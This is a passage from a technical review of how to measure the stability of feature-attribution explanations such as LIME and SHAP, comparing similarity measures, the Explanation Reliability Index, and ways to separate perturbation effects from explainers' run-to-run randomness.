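Developers cannot train a network to maximise Kendall's $\tau$ directly, because it changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Some earlier methods penalised the L1 distance between explanations instead. Wang and Kong show an image with three perturbed explanations, all at an L1 distance of 0.7 from the original explanation but with very different values of $\tau$. Their cosine similarities followed $\tau$ much more closely.

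They support this with a theorem that compares two perturbed vectors with the original. On average, the one with the higher cosine similarity to the original also has a Kendall correlation at least as high, provided that the attributions are non-negative and a series of steps leads from one perturbed vector to the other. Each step must swap two entries or shrink one, without increasing the cosine similarity.

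The theorem is about an average over random originals, so it guarantees nothing for a particular explanation. For example, if the original is (0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22), the reversed vector from change A has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it but a Kendall correlation of −1, while (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03) has a cosine similarity of only 0.74 but a Kendall correlation of 1. Cosine similarity can therefore be a good training target, but it does not replace a rank measure in a test.

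Training with a cosine penalty usually made explanations more stable under attack. Wang and Kong added one to TRADES, a method of adversarial training, and attacked the resulting networks' explanations. The Kendall correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.45 on MNIST digits and from 0.26 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), but only from 0.690 to 0.694 on CIFAR-10. With standard adversarial training on MNIST, the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.16, although they say that the penalty improved every training method they combined it with. Some of the older defences also ranked differently by rank correlation than by top-$k$ overlap. On CIFAR-10, one kept 74% of the top pixels with a Kendall correlation of 0.58, and another kept 70% with a correlation of 0.69.

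A follow-up study, *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), measures top-$k$ overlap, Kendall correlation and cosine similarity, so it doesn't rely on any one of them. Unlike the formula above, its formula for the Kendall correlation counts a pair only if the feature listed first has the larger attribution in both vectors. As printed, the formula gives a score of 0 when the vector (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) is compared with itself.

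### Thresholds and replaced words

The choice of similarity measure matters even more in a test that classes an explanation as unstable when similarity falls below a threshold. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) points out that an overly sensitive measure exaggerates an explainer's weakness and a coarse one understates it. Burger, Walter and colleagues give figures for both problems in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025). They searched short texts for words they could replace with similar ones to change LIME's explanation without changing the predicted class.

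On descriptions of medical symptoms, with a similarity threshold of 50%, the attack succeeded in the following share of cases.

| Measure of similarity | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| "Kendall" | 100% |
| Jaccard overlap | 98% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.5$ | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p=0.9$ | 8% |
| Weighted Jaccard overlap | 2% |

Spearman's footrule adds up the absolute changes in rank. Rank-biased overlap averages the overlap of the top 1, top 2, top 3 and so on, with weights that decline faster when $p$ is smaller.

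A 50% threshold means different things for different measures. Jaccard overlap falls to 50% when a third of the words in the list are new. Rank-biased overlap depends heavily on $p$ when the list is short. The version that Burger and colleagues used in 2024 gives the complete reversal in change A a score of 0.21 with $p=0.5$ but 0.78 with $p=0.9$, so a 50% threshold would miss the reversal with $p=0.9$. It would be better to set each measure's threshold so that it rarely flags two LIME runs on the same text.

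The measure called Kendall counts the positions where the two lists have different words, not the pairs of words that changed order. If the last of ten words moves to the top, every position changes and the similarity is 0. The true Kendall correlation would be 0.6, because the other nine words keep their order. This helps explain why Burger and colleagues found the measure useless with LIME, whose lists vary between runs anyway.

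*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), an earlier study of LIME on text, had already chosen rank-biased overlap. One reason was a simulation with 50,000 permutations of 50 features, in which other measures gave a similarity of zero for over half the permutations. This is not necessarily a fault, because if the permutations were random, about half should have a negative Spearman correlation, and a scale starting at zero would turn all of these into zeros.

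Replaced words cause the same difficulty as shifted pixels. When "vomit" in a patient's text becomes "puked", exact matching treats the first word as lost and the second as new, although the explanation's meaning has not changed. Burger and colleagues therefore count synonyms as partial matches. In tabular data, a similar problem arises when attribution moves between two strongly correlated features, such as income and savings. Grouping such features before measuring drift would remove the problem, provided that the user does not need to know which one the model relied on.

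### Matching the distance to the use

**Ranked reasons given to a person.** Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues recommend Spearman correlation when users see a short list of features ranked by absolute importance, and cosine or Euclidean distance when they see the whole vector (*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, 2021). They compared explainers' attributions with the known feature contributions in simple models across 20 datasets. The most accurate explainer was LIME by cosine and Euclidean similarity, but a method that replaces one feature at a time with values from other records was the most accurate by Spearman correlation.

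Spearman correlation over all the features is poorly suited to explanations that list only a few, though. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues say that mistakes about highly important features should count for more, but exchanging the features ranked 1st and 5th lowers the correlation exactly as much as exchanging those ranked 35th and 39th. They also note that the order of many unimportant features can vary at random. If a lender gives applicants three reasons, top-3 overlap is closer to what they see. For a refusal, the ranking should include only features that counted against the application, since ranking by absolute value could list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour.

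The tester can keep near-ties from dominating the result by counting a reason as retained if its new attribution is within a small margin of the last one on the list. With a margin of 0.05, the top-2 overlap in change A rises from 0 to 1. In that case, it would be reasonable to tell the person that the four features matter about equally instead of ranking them.

When it matters whether a feature counted for or against the outcome, the tester should check the signs directly. Cosine distance uses the signs but gives little weight to small attributions. If (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) changes to (0.90, −0.05, 0.05), the cosine distance is only 0.006.

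*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) defines two suitable measures, which it uses to compare explanations from two models. Sign agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that appear in both top-$k$ lists with the same sign. Signed-set agreement is 1 if both lists contain the same features with the same signs, and 0 otherwise. For the loan applicant whose debt ratio changed sign, sign agreement among the top three features is 2/3 and signed-set agreement is 0. With $k=2$, both would be 1 because the debt ratio ranks third. $k$ should therefore cover every feature whose direction the user will see. Limiting the comparison to the top features keeps sign changes in near-zero attributions from affecting the result.

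If people will use the sizes of the attributions, the L1 distance is the easiest to interpret. When all the attributions are non-negative and add up to 1, half the L1 distance is the share of the total that moved from some features to others. In change A, 8% of the attribution moved, and in change B, 30% did. Euclidean distance has no such simple meaning.

Normalised values suit a user who wants to know each feature's share. A user who reads that income added 0.20 to the approval probability needs the drift in units of probability, without normalisation. The largest change in any single attribution is also worth reporting for the second user, because the L1 distance does not show how concentrated the change is.

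## The Explanation Reliability Index: one noise test with interchangeable distances

The Explanation Reliability Index (ERI), which Sengupta and colleagues published in February 2026, lets the tester choose the distance between explanations. Its five components each measure how far explanations drift when one thing changes: the noise in the input, the redundancy between features, the model's training checkpoint, the data distribution, or the time step in a sequence. The noise component, ERI-S, is the closest to MESD's test, but it uses no masking.

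### The noise score and its guarantee

The tester adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ with noise scale σ to every feature, averages the drift, and converts the average to a score:

$$\Delta_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[d(\phi(x),\phi(x+\delta))\big],\qquad \text{ERI-S}(x)=\frac{1}{1+\Delta_S(x)}.$$

In the four-feature linear model from earlier, the exact attributions are $w_jx_j$, so adding noise $\delta_j$ to feature $j$ changes its attribution by $w_j\delta_j$. With σ = 0.1 and Euclidean distance, the mean drift is about 0.094, so the score is 0.91.

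A guarantee follows if the explanation never moves more than $L$ times as far as the input. The mean drift is then at most $L$ times the mean length of the noise, so

$$\text{ERI-S}(x)\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\delta\rVert}.$$

In the linear example, $L$ is 0.8 and the noise has a mean length of 0.19, so the score is guaranteed to be at least 0.87. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so either $L$ has to hold everywhere or the tester has to cut off the largest draws.

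Sengupta and colleagues put this version in their appendix. Their main theorem instead combines a limit on how fast the model's output changes with the input and a limit on how fast the explanation changes with the output. The second limit treats the explanation as a function of the output alone, which rarely holds with several features. In the linear model, as shown earlier, attributions can change while the output stays the same, so no finite limit exists. Their example where the bound is exact avoids this problem because it has only one feature, whose attribution is proportional to the output.

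The definition allows any non-negative measure of dissimilarity, but the proofs assume a metric. Cosine distance is not a metric because it violates the triangle inequality. The distance from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1, but the distances from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (0, 1) are about 0.29 each, which add up to only 0.58. Distances based on rank correlation are not metrics either, since two different vectors with the same ranking are at distance zero.

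The noise bound, though, needs the limit $L$, not the triangle inequality, and these measures can break that limit too. Tiny noise can swap two nearly tied features, which changes a rank distance by a fixed amount. Cosine distance jumps near the zero vector, where (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are at the maximum distance of 2. A tester can still use either measure in the index, but the score may come with no useful guarantee.

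Jumps in the model's output have the same effect. Sengupta and colleagues prove that an explainer whose attributions track the output cannot be stable where the output is discontinuous, as it is at the splits of a decision tree.

### Averaging before or after inverting

ERI inverts the mean drift, while Popoola and Sheppard's MESD inverts each drift before averaging. For drifts of 0 and 1, the first calculation gives 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67, and the second gives the average of 1 and 0.5, or 0.75.

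The convexity of $1/(1+D)$, which keeps MESD's order from ever giving the lower value, also gives the exact size of the gap. Write $m$ for the mean drift, subtract the curve's tangent at $m$, and average over the $K$ copies. The linear part cancels, leaving

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{1+D_k}-\frac{1}{1+m}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{(D_k-m)^2}{(1+m)^2(1+D_k)}.$$

Every term on the right-hand side is zero or positive, and all of them are zero only if every copy drifts equally far. For drifts of 0 and 1, the right-hand side is 0.083, the difference between 0.75 and 0.67. With MESD's normalised attributions, where no drift exceeds 2, it is at most 0.18.

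That is enough to change which explainer scores higher. An explainer that drifts by 0.4 on every copy scores 0.71 either way, which is higher than the score of an explainer with drifts of 0 and 1 under ERI's order, but lower under MESD's. MESD's order gives little weight to rare failures, since one copy among $K$ can lower the score by at most $1/K$. If 99 copies do not move and one drifts by 100 (possible only without normalisation), MESD's order gives 0.99 and ERI's gives 0.50. Someone worried about occasional large changes would prefer ERI's order, although a single outlier can then determine the result.

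The number of copies also matters more for ERI. With one copy, the two orders give the same score. If drifts of 0 and 1 are equally likely, the expected ERI score is 0.75 with one copy, 0.71 with two, and approaches 0.67 as the number grows. Under MESD's order, it is 0.75 for any number of copies. Sengupta and colleagues used 500 copies, which makes this bias negligible.

They also calculate how many draws an accurate estimate needs if drifts lie between 0 and 1. Their table gives about 600 draws for an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, but their formula gives 738. They say that cosine distance always stays between 0 and 1, but it exceeds 1 when the angle between two attribution vectors is more than 90 degrees.

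*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) also uses Gaussian noise, but computes its score by subtracting the mean drift from 1. Because this conversion is linear, averaging before or after it gives the same score. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of non-negative shares that each add up to 1, so it cannot reflect a change of sign. With natural logarithms, the divergence is at most about 0.69, so the score cannot fall below about 0.31, but with base-2 logarithms it can reach 0.

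### What a drift of 1 means

ERI's score depends on the units of the attributions, as GESD's does, because a drift of 1 scores 0.5 in any unit. If a model forecasts electricity demand and its attributions drift by 50 megawatts on average, the score is 0.02. In gigawatts, the same drift is 0.05 and the score is 0.95.

The same goes for switching between distances. Change B from the previous section would score 0.63 by L1 distance, 0.74 by Euclidean distance and 0.90 by cosine distance. All three scores describe the same change, so the 0.90 is not evidence of greater stability. A threshold such as 0.8 is therefore meaningful only after the tester has fixed both the distance and its scale.

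An advantage of ERI is that multiplying every drift by the same number changes the scores but not the ranking of the explainers, because each score depends only on the mean drift. With MESD's order of operations, the ranking can change. Dividing all the drifts in the earlier example by ten gives 0.962 for the explainer with equal drifts and 0.955 for the other, which reverses their ranking.

Sengupta and colleagues note that the property fails for non-linear changes of distance. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance is such a change. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared Euclidean distance, so the two rank neighbours identically, but their averages can still rank explainers differently. Suppose one explainer has Euclidean drifts of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0 and 0.9. The second is more stable by mean Euclidean distance (0.45 against 0.50), but the first is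 more stable by mean cosine distance (0.125 against 0.203).

Dividing the drift by the length of the original attribution vector removes the units, and the appendix lists this normalisation for ERI-S. A drift of 1 then means that the change is as long as the original vector. However, this division makes short vectors look less stable, as SmoothGrad's did under relative input stability.

### Agreement about explainers, disagreement about inputs

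To test whether the distance matters, Sengupta and colleagues recomputed their scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances. The scores changed slightly, and the rankings of explainers had pairwise Spearman correlations of at least 0.92. They conclude that ERI's qualitative patterns are robust to the choice of distance.

The paper does not state which datasets or components this comparison covers, and its appendix has no section on it. The results table gives one unexplained number for each of seven methods, one of which assigns importance at random. If the rankings cover these seven, a correlation of at least 0.92 allows at most two swaps between neighbours in the ranking. That is close agreement, but a swap could still reverse the top two methods. Including the random method also raises the correlation, since almost any distance will rank it last.

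Wasserstein distance requires a further choice that the paper does not describe. It measures the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, so the tester has to define how far apart two features are. The tester could instead ignore which feature each value belongs to and compare the two lists as unordered sets of values. Change A from the previous section, which reverses the order of four attributions, would then have a drift of zero.

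None of the three is a rank measure, so the comparison leaves out the kind of disagreement that was sharpest in the intrusion-detection study. Even close agreement about explainers would not show that two distances agree about individual inputs. Take two explainers and two loan applicants, with these drifts:

| Explainer | Applicant | Distance 1 | Distance 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| P | First | 0.1 | 0.3 |
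| P | Second | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Q | First | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Q | Second | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Both distances give P a mean drift of 0.2 and Q a mean drift of 0.6, but for each explainer they rank different applicants' explanations as less stable. Averaging cancels this disagreement because the gap between explainers is larger than the differences between applicants. A developer choosing an explainer could use either distance here. The choice matters for a lender deciding which applicants' explanations to withhold, who would need the correlation between the distances across inputs, calculated separately for each explainer.

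*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found partial agreement of this kind when comparing models. It converts the local Lipschitz ratio to a score with the same formula, $1/(1+\text{ratio})$, and compares that score with its own index, which gives more weight to changes in highly ranked features. Both scores rate a random forest as the most stable model, but they differ on gradient-boosted models. The paper attributes the difference to the worst-case ratio, which counts instability in minor features that its index mostly discounts.

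### Stable explanations with no use

Constant explanations have zero drift by definition. To measure how useful such explanations are, Sengupta and colleagues trained a model on only the features that each explainer ranked highest and recorded its R², the share of the variation in the target that the model predicts.

| Explainer | Drift under noise | Temporal drift | Temporal score | R² from top features |
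|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient × Input | 0.136 | 3.874 | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean attribution | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Label only | not given | 0.587 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The constant explainer gets a perfect score, but its top features predict nothing. Gradient × Input is the most useful of the four and has the lowest temporal score. Sengupta and colleagues infer that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The table supports only the claim that it is not sufficient. If a high temporal score were necessary, Gradient × Input could not be the most useful.

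Gradient × Input's low temporal score may not be a fault. The temporal component compares explanations at successive time steps, when the input has changed. For a linear model, Gradient × Input returns $w_jx_j$, so its attributions must change when the data changes, just as they must when a tester masks a feature. Under noise alone, the same explainer scores 0.88. The appendix lists cosine distance for the temporal component, but cosine distance never exceeds 2, so the drift of 3.874 cannot be a cosine distance.

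The R² column measures how well an explainer selects features for a whole dataset, not how well it explains one prediction. The mean-attribution explainer also gives every input the same explanation, but that explanation is an average of real attributions, so some of its top features are useful. A constant explainer that happened to list the best features would do well on both measures without providing any information specific to an individual applicant's case.

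### Problems in the drift table

The paper's main table reports "drift" for explainers on three datasets: brain recordings (EEG), human activity from motion sensors, and electricity load in Norway. The figures for the noise component follow.

| Method | EEG | Activity | Electricity load |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.9968 | 0.9966 | 0.9977 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.9976 | 0.9944 | 0.9966 |
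| Permutation importance | 0.9964 | 0.9954 | 0.9966 |
| SHAP | 0.9488 | 0.7551 | 0.9768 |
| MCIR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 7.0658 | 32.5557 | 6.3557 |

If 0.9968 were a drift, Integrated Gradients would score 0.50 on EEG, but the appendix gives its *score* as about 0.997. Its scores on the other two datasets also match the table. So most of this column appears to contain scores, where higher is better, while MCIR's zeros are drifts, where lower is better. Relying on the heading would make SHAP look like the most stable of the first four methods, when it is probably the least stable.

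The random explainer's figures may have yet another origin. The appendix describes this explainer's noise scores as negative, which is impossible under $1/(1+\Delta)$. Parts of the appendix use a different formula, 1 minus the normalised drift, that can give negative values. The table's 7.0658 may be such a score with its minus sign missing.

In the column for model checkpoints, SHAP has an impossible drift of −0.2885 on the activity data. An average of distances cannot be negative, and this one would convert to a score of 1.41, above the maximum of 1. The value is probably a cosine similarity, which can be negative, since the appendix describes the checkpoint measure as the cosine similarity between average attributions at consecutive checkpoints. If so, SHAP's average explanations pointed in partly opposite directions as training progressed.

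When the noise column is read as scores, it supports only one comparison. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, was less stable than the other three ordinary explainers on all three datasets. Those three scored within 0.003 of one another on each dataset, too close to rank. The paper does not state the noise scale, so a score of 0.997 could mean that the explainer was stable or that the noise was very small.

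The same scores weaken the claim that more reliable explainers are more useful. Sengupta and colleagues describe permutation importance as a low-reliability baseline. In their feature-selection test on the electricity data, it had an R² of 0.33, against 0.69 for DeepLIFT. Stability under noise did not predict this difference, since the two methods have identical noise scores on that dataset. SHAP has a lower noise score than either, and an R² of 0.61.

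Sengupta and colleagues' own method, MCIR, comes out best. It scores a feature by how much information the feature adds about the target beyond what closely related features already provide. According to a note to the table, MCIR's drift is zero by construction, so the zero is assumed, not measured. A drift of zero also conflicts with their description of MCIR as dependent on the input. Gaussian noise can turn an input into any other, so a mean distance of exactly zero requires the same explanation for almost every input. In the appendix, they describe MCIR as a set of weights applied to another explainer's attributions, but fixed weights would not stop those attributions from changing.

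Sengupta (2026) calls MCIR a global procedure, meaning that it ranks features for a dataset instead of explaining single predictions. It therefore gets a perfect score on the noise test for the same reason the constant explainer does. It may still be a good way to rank features. Sengupta reports that its advantage was clearest when the experiment added near-duplicate features, and that comparisons with SHAP and other methods on real data were mixed. Showing that MCIR gives stable explanations of individual predictions would require recomputing its weighted attributions for every noisy copy and reporting the drift.

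## Separating the effect of a perturbation from the explainer's own randomness

LIME and KernelSHAP can give different attributions for the same input on two runs. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a loan applicant whom a model confidently classed as a bad risk. One SHAP run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three reasons. A second run on the same trained model listed savings, checking account status and credit history. A stability test that uses such an explainer, as MESD does with LIME and SHAP, counts this randomness as drift.

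### How much two runs can differ

How much an explainer's output varies between runs depends on the model and the input. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on single records from an artificial dataset with eight features, and the top three features varied between runs. But on a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS risk scores, LIME selected nearly the same features in all 50 runs.

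LIME's settings also affect how much its explanations vary between runs. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, explained one credit application ten times under each of two settings. The explanations were consistent under the first setting but differed on every run under the second, which had a poorly chosen kernel width (which controls how quickly a variant's weight falls with distance) and regression penalty.

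Two proposed indices measure how consistent LIME's explanations are across repeated runs. The first is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. The second is the share of pairs of runs in which the 95% confidence intervals for a feature's coefficient overlap. The second index is easy to misread because noisier runs have wider intervals. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, two of them overlap 99.4% of the time, however noisy LIME is. A low value means that the coefficients vary more than the regression formula implies, though the variation may still be small.

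SHAP's attributions can vary with the choice of background records as well as with the sampled subsets of features. Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new background records for each of five runs. For one neural network on a credit-scoring dataset with ten features, the top feature differed in 43% of pairs of runs. KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 subsets covered every subset of the ten features, so the background must have caused the variation, and a larger budget would not have reduced it.

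For the same network, 49% of the pairs disagreed by more than a reference level for random disagreement when measured by top-3 overlap, but almost none did when measured by Euclidean distance. This is partly because the Euclidean reference level is lenient. With ten features, the formula sets it at 0.125 or more, nearly a third of the assumed total attribution of 0.4.

### Deriving the noise floor

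Let $A$ be the explainer's output for the original input and $B$ its output for a perturbed copy. Each is an average output, $a$ or $b$, plus a random error with mean zero:

$$A-B=(a-b)+(\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B).$$

Now square the length of this difference and take the average. The products of $a-b$ with the errors vanish because the errors average zero, and the product of the two errors vanishes because the runs are independent. This leaves

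$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A-B\rVert_2^2=\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\operatorname{Var}A_j+\operatorname{Var}B_j\big).$$

With no perturbation, the first term is zero and the second remains. Suppose there are ten features and each attribution has a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs. The variances add up to 0.004 for one run and 0.008 for the difference between two runs, so the root-mean-square drift is $\sqrt{0.008}$, or 0.089. The formula $1/(1+D)$ converts this to a score of about 0.92, although the input has not changed.

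Real drift and noise add as squares, so the noise matters most when the real drift is small.

| Real drift | Score without noise | Root-mean-square drift with noise | Score with noise |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.089 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.102 | 0.91 |
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.219 | 0.82 |

A noisy explainer whose average output does not change under the perturbation therefore scores 0.92, lower than a noise-free explainer whose output drifts by 0.05.

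If the estimates are unbiased, $a$ and $b$ are the correct attributions. KernelSHAP is close to unbiased. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, could not prove that the standard version is unbiased, but over 250 runs on a census-income prediction, nearly all of its error was variance. LIME's usual regression adds some bias to reduce variance, as Visani and colleagues note. The formula still holds with bias, but $a-b$ is then the difference between average outputs, which may not equal the difference between correct attributions.

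### Attribution separability

Conti and colleagues measure run-to-run randomness without perturbing the input. They explain the same record 50 times, estimate a smooth distribution of importance for each feature, and rank the features by their averages. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separation is

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p(t),q(t))\,dt}{\int\max(p(t),q(t))\,dt}.$$

This continuous version of the Jaccard distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

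For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and averages $\Delta$ apart, the separation is

$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Reaching 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations, or 0.053 when σ = 0.02. If the errors are independent, a single run then puts the two features in the wrong order about 3% of the time. With a gap of only 0.02, the separation is 0.55 and the order is wrong in 24% of runs.

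The experiments used 50 records from each of four tabular datasets (Diabetes, Heart Disease, Mobile and Churn) and four kinds of model. The explainers were SHAP, LIME, a random baseline and DiCE, which searches for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. The results for a random forest, as shares of records, were as follows:

| Dataset | SHAP has higher $k$ than LIME | LIME has higher $k$ than SHAP | LIME ties with random | DiCE ties with random |
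|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Churn | 100% | 0% | 18% | 96% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 10% | 34% |
| Heart Disease | 64% | 26% | 20% | 64% |
| Mobile | 84% | 4% | 0% | 82% |

SHAP had a perfect record on Churn and Diabetes because its attributions were practically identical on every run, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large number of samples. Hwang and colleagues changed the background records between runs and found that up to 30% of pairs exceeded their top-3 reference on a diabetes dataset. SHAP can therefore look deterministic or unstable depending on what the tester allows to vary.

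A value of $k=3$ means that the top three features are well separated from one another, but the fourth overlaps with at least one of them, most likely the third. A reader can therefore trust the first two places more than the third. Conti and colleagues also offer a group version that checks whether the top $k$ features are separated from all the rest. On Churn, about 60% of LIME explanations passed this check for a group of six features but only about 30% for a group of four, so the best cutoff is not always near the top of the list.

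A low $k$ can come from noisy attributions or from features that are almost equally important. The measure is also computed from each feature's distribution separately, so it doesn't account for correlated errors. If one attribution is always 0.01 above another while both vary by 0.05 between runs, their order never changes, but their separation is only about 0.15. As with other stability measures, a constant explainer can get the highest possible value.

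### MeTFA: testing attributions under noise

In *Is your explanation stable?*, Gan, Ji and colleagues (2022) introduced an earlier method that does perturb the input, the Median Test for Feature Attribution (MeTFA). It adds noise to the input several times, explains each noisy copy once, and tests whether each feature's median attribution is above or below a threshold.

If the median is at or below the threshold, each attribution has at most a 50% chance of exceeding it, so the test is like counting heads in coin tosses. With the default of ten copies and a 5% significance level, a feature counts as significantly important if at least nine of the ten attributions exceed the threshold. The probability of nine or more heads in ten tosses is 1.1%, while the probability of eight or more is 5.5%, slightly above the 5% level. Features that pass neither this test nor the opposite one remain undecided.

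This test requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works with few copies. However, it is run separately on each pixel. If every median in a 224 by 224 image lay exactly on the threshold, about 540 pixels would still appear significantly important by chance.

MeTFA also produces a smoothed map, which averages only the attributions inside a confidence interval for the median. For ten copies, the published definition averages the second to eighth smallest values. This drops one low value and two high ones, which lowers the average slightly.

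Gan and colleagues tested MeTFA's smoothing on RISE, which explains an image by hiding random parts of it. Under noise, the standard deviation of RISE's attributions averaged 0.116 on one network, and MeTFA reduced it to about 0.05. Averaging alone could account for this reduction, because each smoothed map pooled ten explanations, and averaging ten independent explanations can reduce a standard deviation by a factor of up to 3.2. The comparison with SmoothGrad is fairer because both methods used the same noisy copies. With ten copies, MeTFA's standard deviation was only 5% to 6% lower than SmoothGrad's. In a separate test of faithfulness on clean images, smoothing lowered RISE's score from 0.40 to 0.37 but raised that of another explainer, IGOS, from 0.24 to 0.28.

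For a random explainer such as RISE or LIME, the spread of attributions across noisy copies of the input includes the explainer's own randomness. A feature may be undecided because its attribution changes with the input or because it varies between runs on the same input. Repeating the test on the unperturbed input would help distinguish these causes.

### Measuring the floor alongside the drift

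The same check works for any stability score. The tester explains the unperturbed input several times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine an explainer's random draws) and reports how much the explanations drift between those runs alongside how much they drift under perturbation. Conti and colleagues found that for LIME, SHAP and DiCE, five runs gave much the same separations as 50, except on Mobile, where five runs overstated them.

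Patel measured such a floor for 120 people in the income data by running each explainer twice before replacing the people's ages with the midpoints of broad age bands. Between the two runs, the age attribution typically moved by 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME, in each explainer's own units. Across six ways of forming the bands, KernelSHAP's change was 2.4 to 59 times its floor, while LIME's exceeded its floor in only two. Without the floor, the other four LIME changes would also have looked like effects of the age bands.

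For squared Euclidean drift, the tester can also estimate how much the perturbation itself contributed. This requires explaining each perturbed copy twice. Two runs on the same input differ by a squared distance that averages twice the variance at that input, so

$$\lVert a-b\rVert_2^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert A-B\rVert_2^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert A-A'\rVert_2^2-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert B-B'\rVert_2^2,$$

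where $A'$ and $B'$ are the second runs. The estimate for a single copy can be negative, so it is better to average over many copies. Subtracting the drifts without squaring them gives the wrong answer. In the second row of the noise table, it would give 0.013 instead of 0.05. Rank correlations and top-$k$ overlaps have no such formula, so for them the tester should report the two results side by side.

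Comparing every perturbed copy with a single run on the original puts that run's error into every comparison, and adding more copies does not average it away. Using the mean of ten runs as the reference would cut the variance of that error to a tenth.

Using more samples in the explainer lowers the floor. Covert and Lee show that the variance of an unbiased version of KernelSHAP is inversely proportional to the number of sampled subsets, so halving the floor takes four times as many subsets. Lowering it from 0.089 to 0.01 would take about 80 times as many. In their experiments, pairing each sampled subset with its complement reduces the variance without extra computation.

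Using more background records, or a fixed set of them, reduces the randomness that comes from the background. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing random records with 100 cluster centres, which made runs agree much more closely but changed what SHAP was estimating. For a decision tree, they compared the explanations from each method with explanations based on all the training data. The top three features differed by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons when they used cluster centres and 6% when they used random records.

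### Fixing the random seed

Using the same seed for the original and the perturbed copy takes less computation. The two errors are then usually similar and largely cancel, which lowers the expected squared drift by twice the sum of their covariances. If the errors in the ten-feature example have a correlation of 0.9, the floor falls from 0.089 to 0.028, making a small effect of the perturbation much easier to detect.

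However, the errors are still in both vectors, so a fixed-seed test can show almost no drift for an explainer that would give different reasons with another seed. In Patel's LIME results, changing the seed disturbed the ranking more than changing the data did. The median rank correlation between explanations before and after the change to age was at least 0.986 with the same seed, compared with 0.944 between two seeds on unchanged data.

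Rerunning the explainer on the unperturbed input with the same seed can't show how much its output varies by chance, since a fully seeded explainer returns the same vector every time. The seed setting may not control all the randomness. Hwang and colleagues found that KernelSHAP's seed for sampling subsets had no effect when the explainer used only some of the possible subsets.

A tester who fixes the seed should therefore repeat the whole test with several seeds and report how much the explanations of the original input differ between them. An applicant who receives one explanation of a refusal sees the result of only one seed, and these differences indicate whether another run would have given different reasons.
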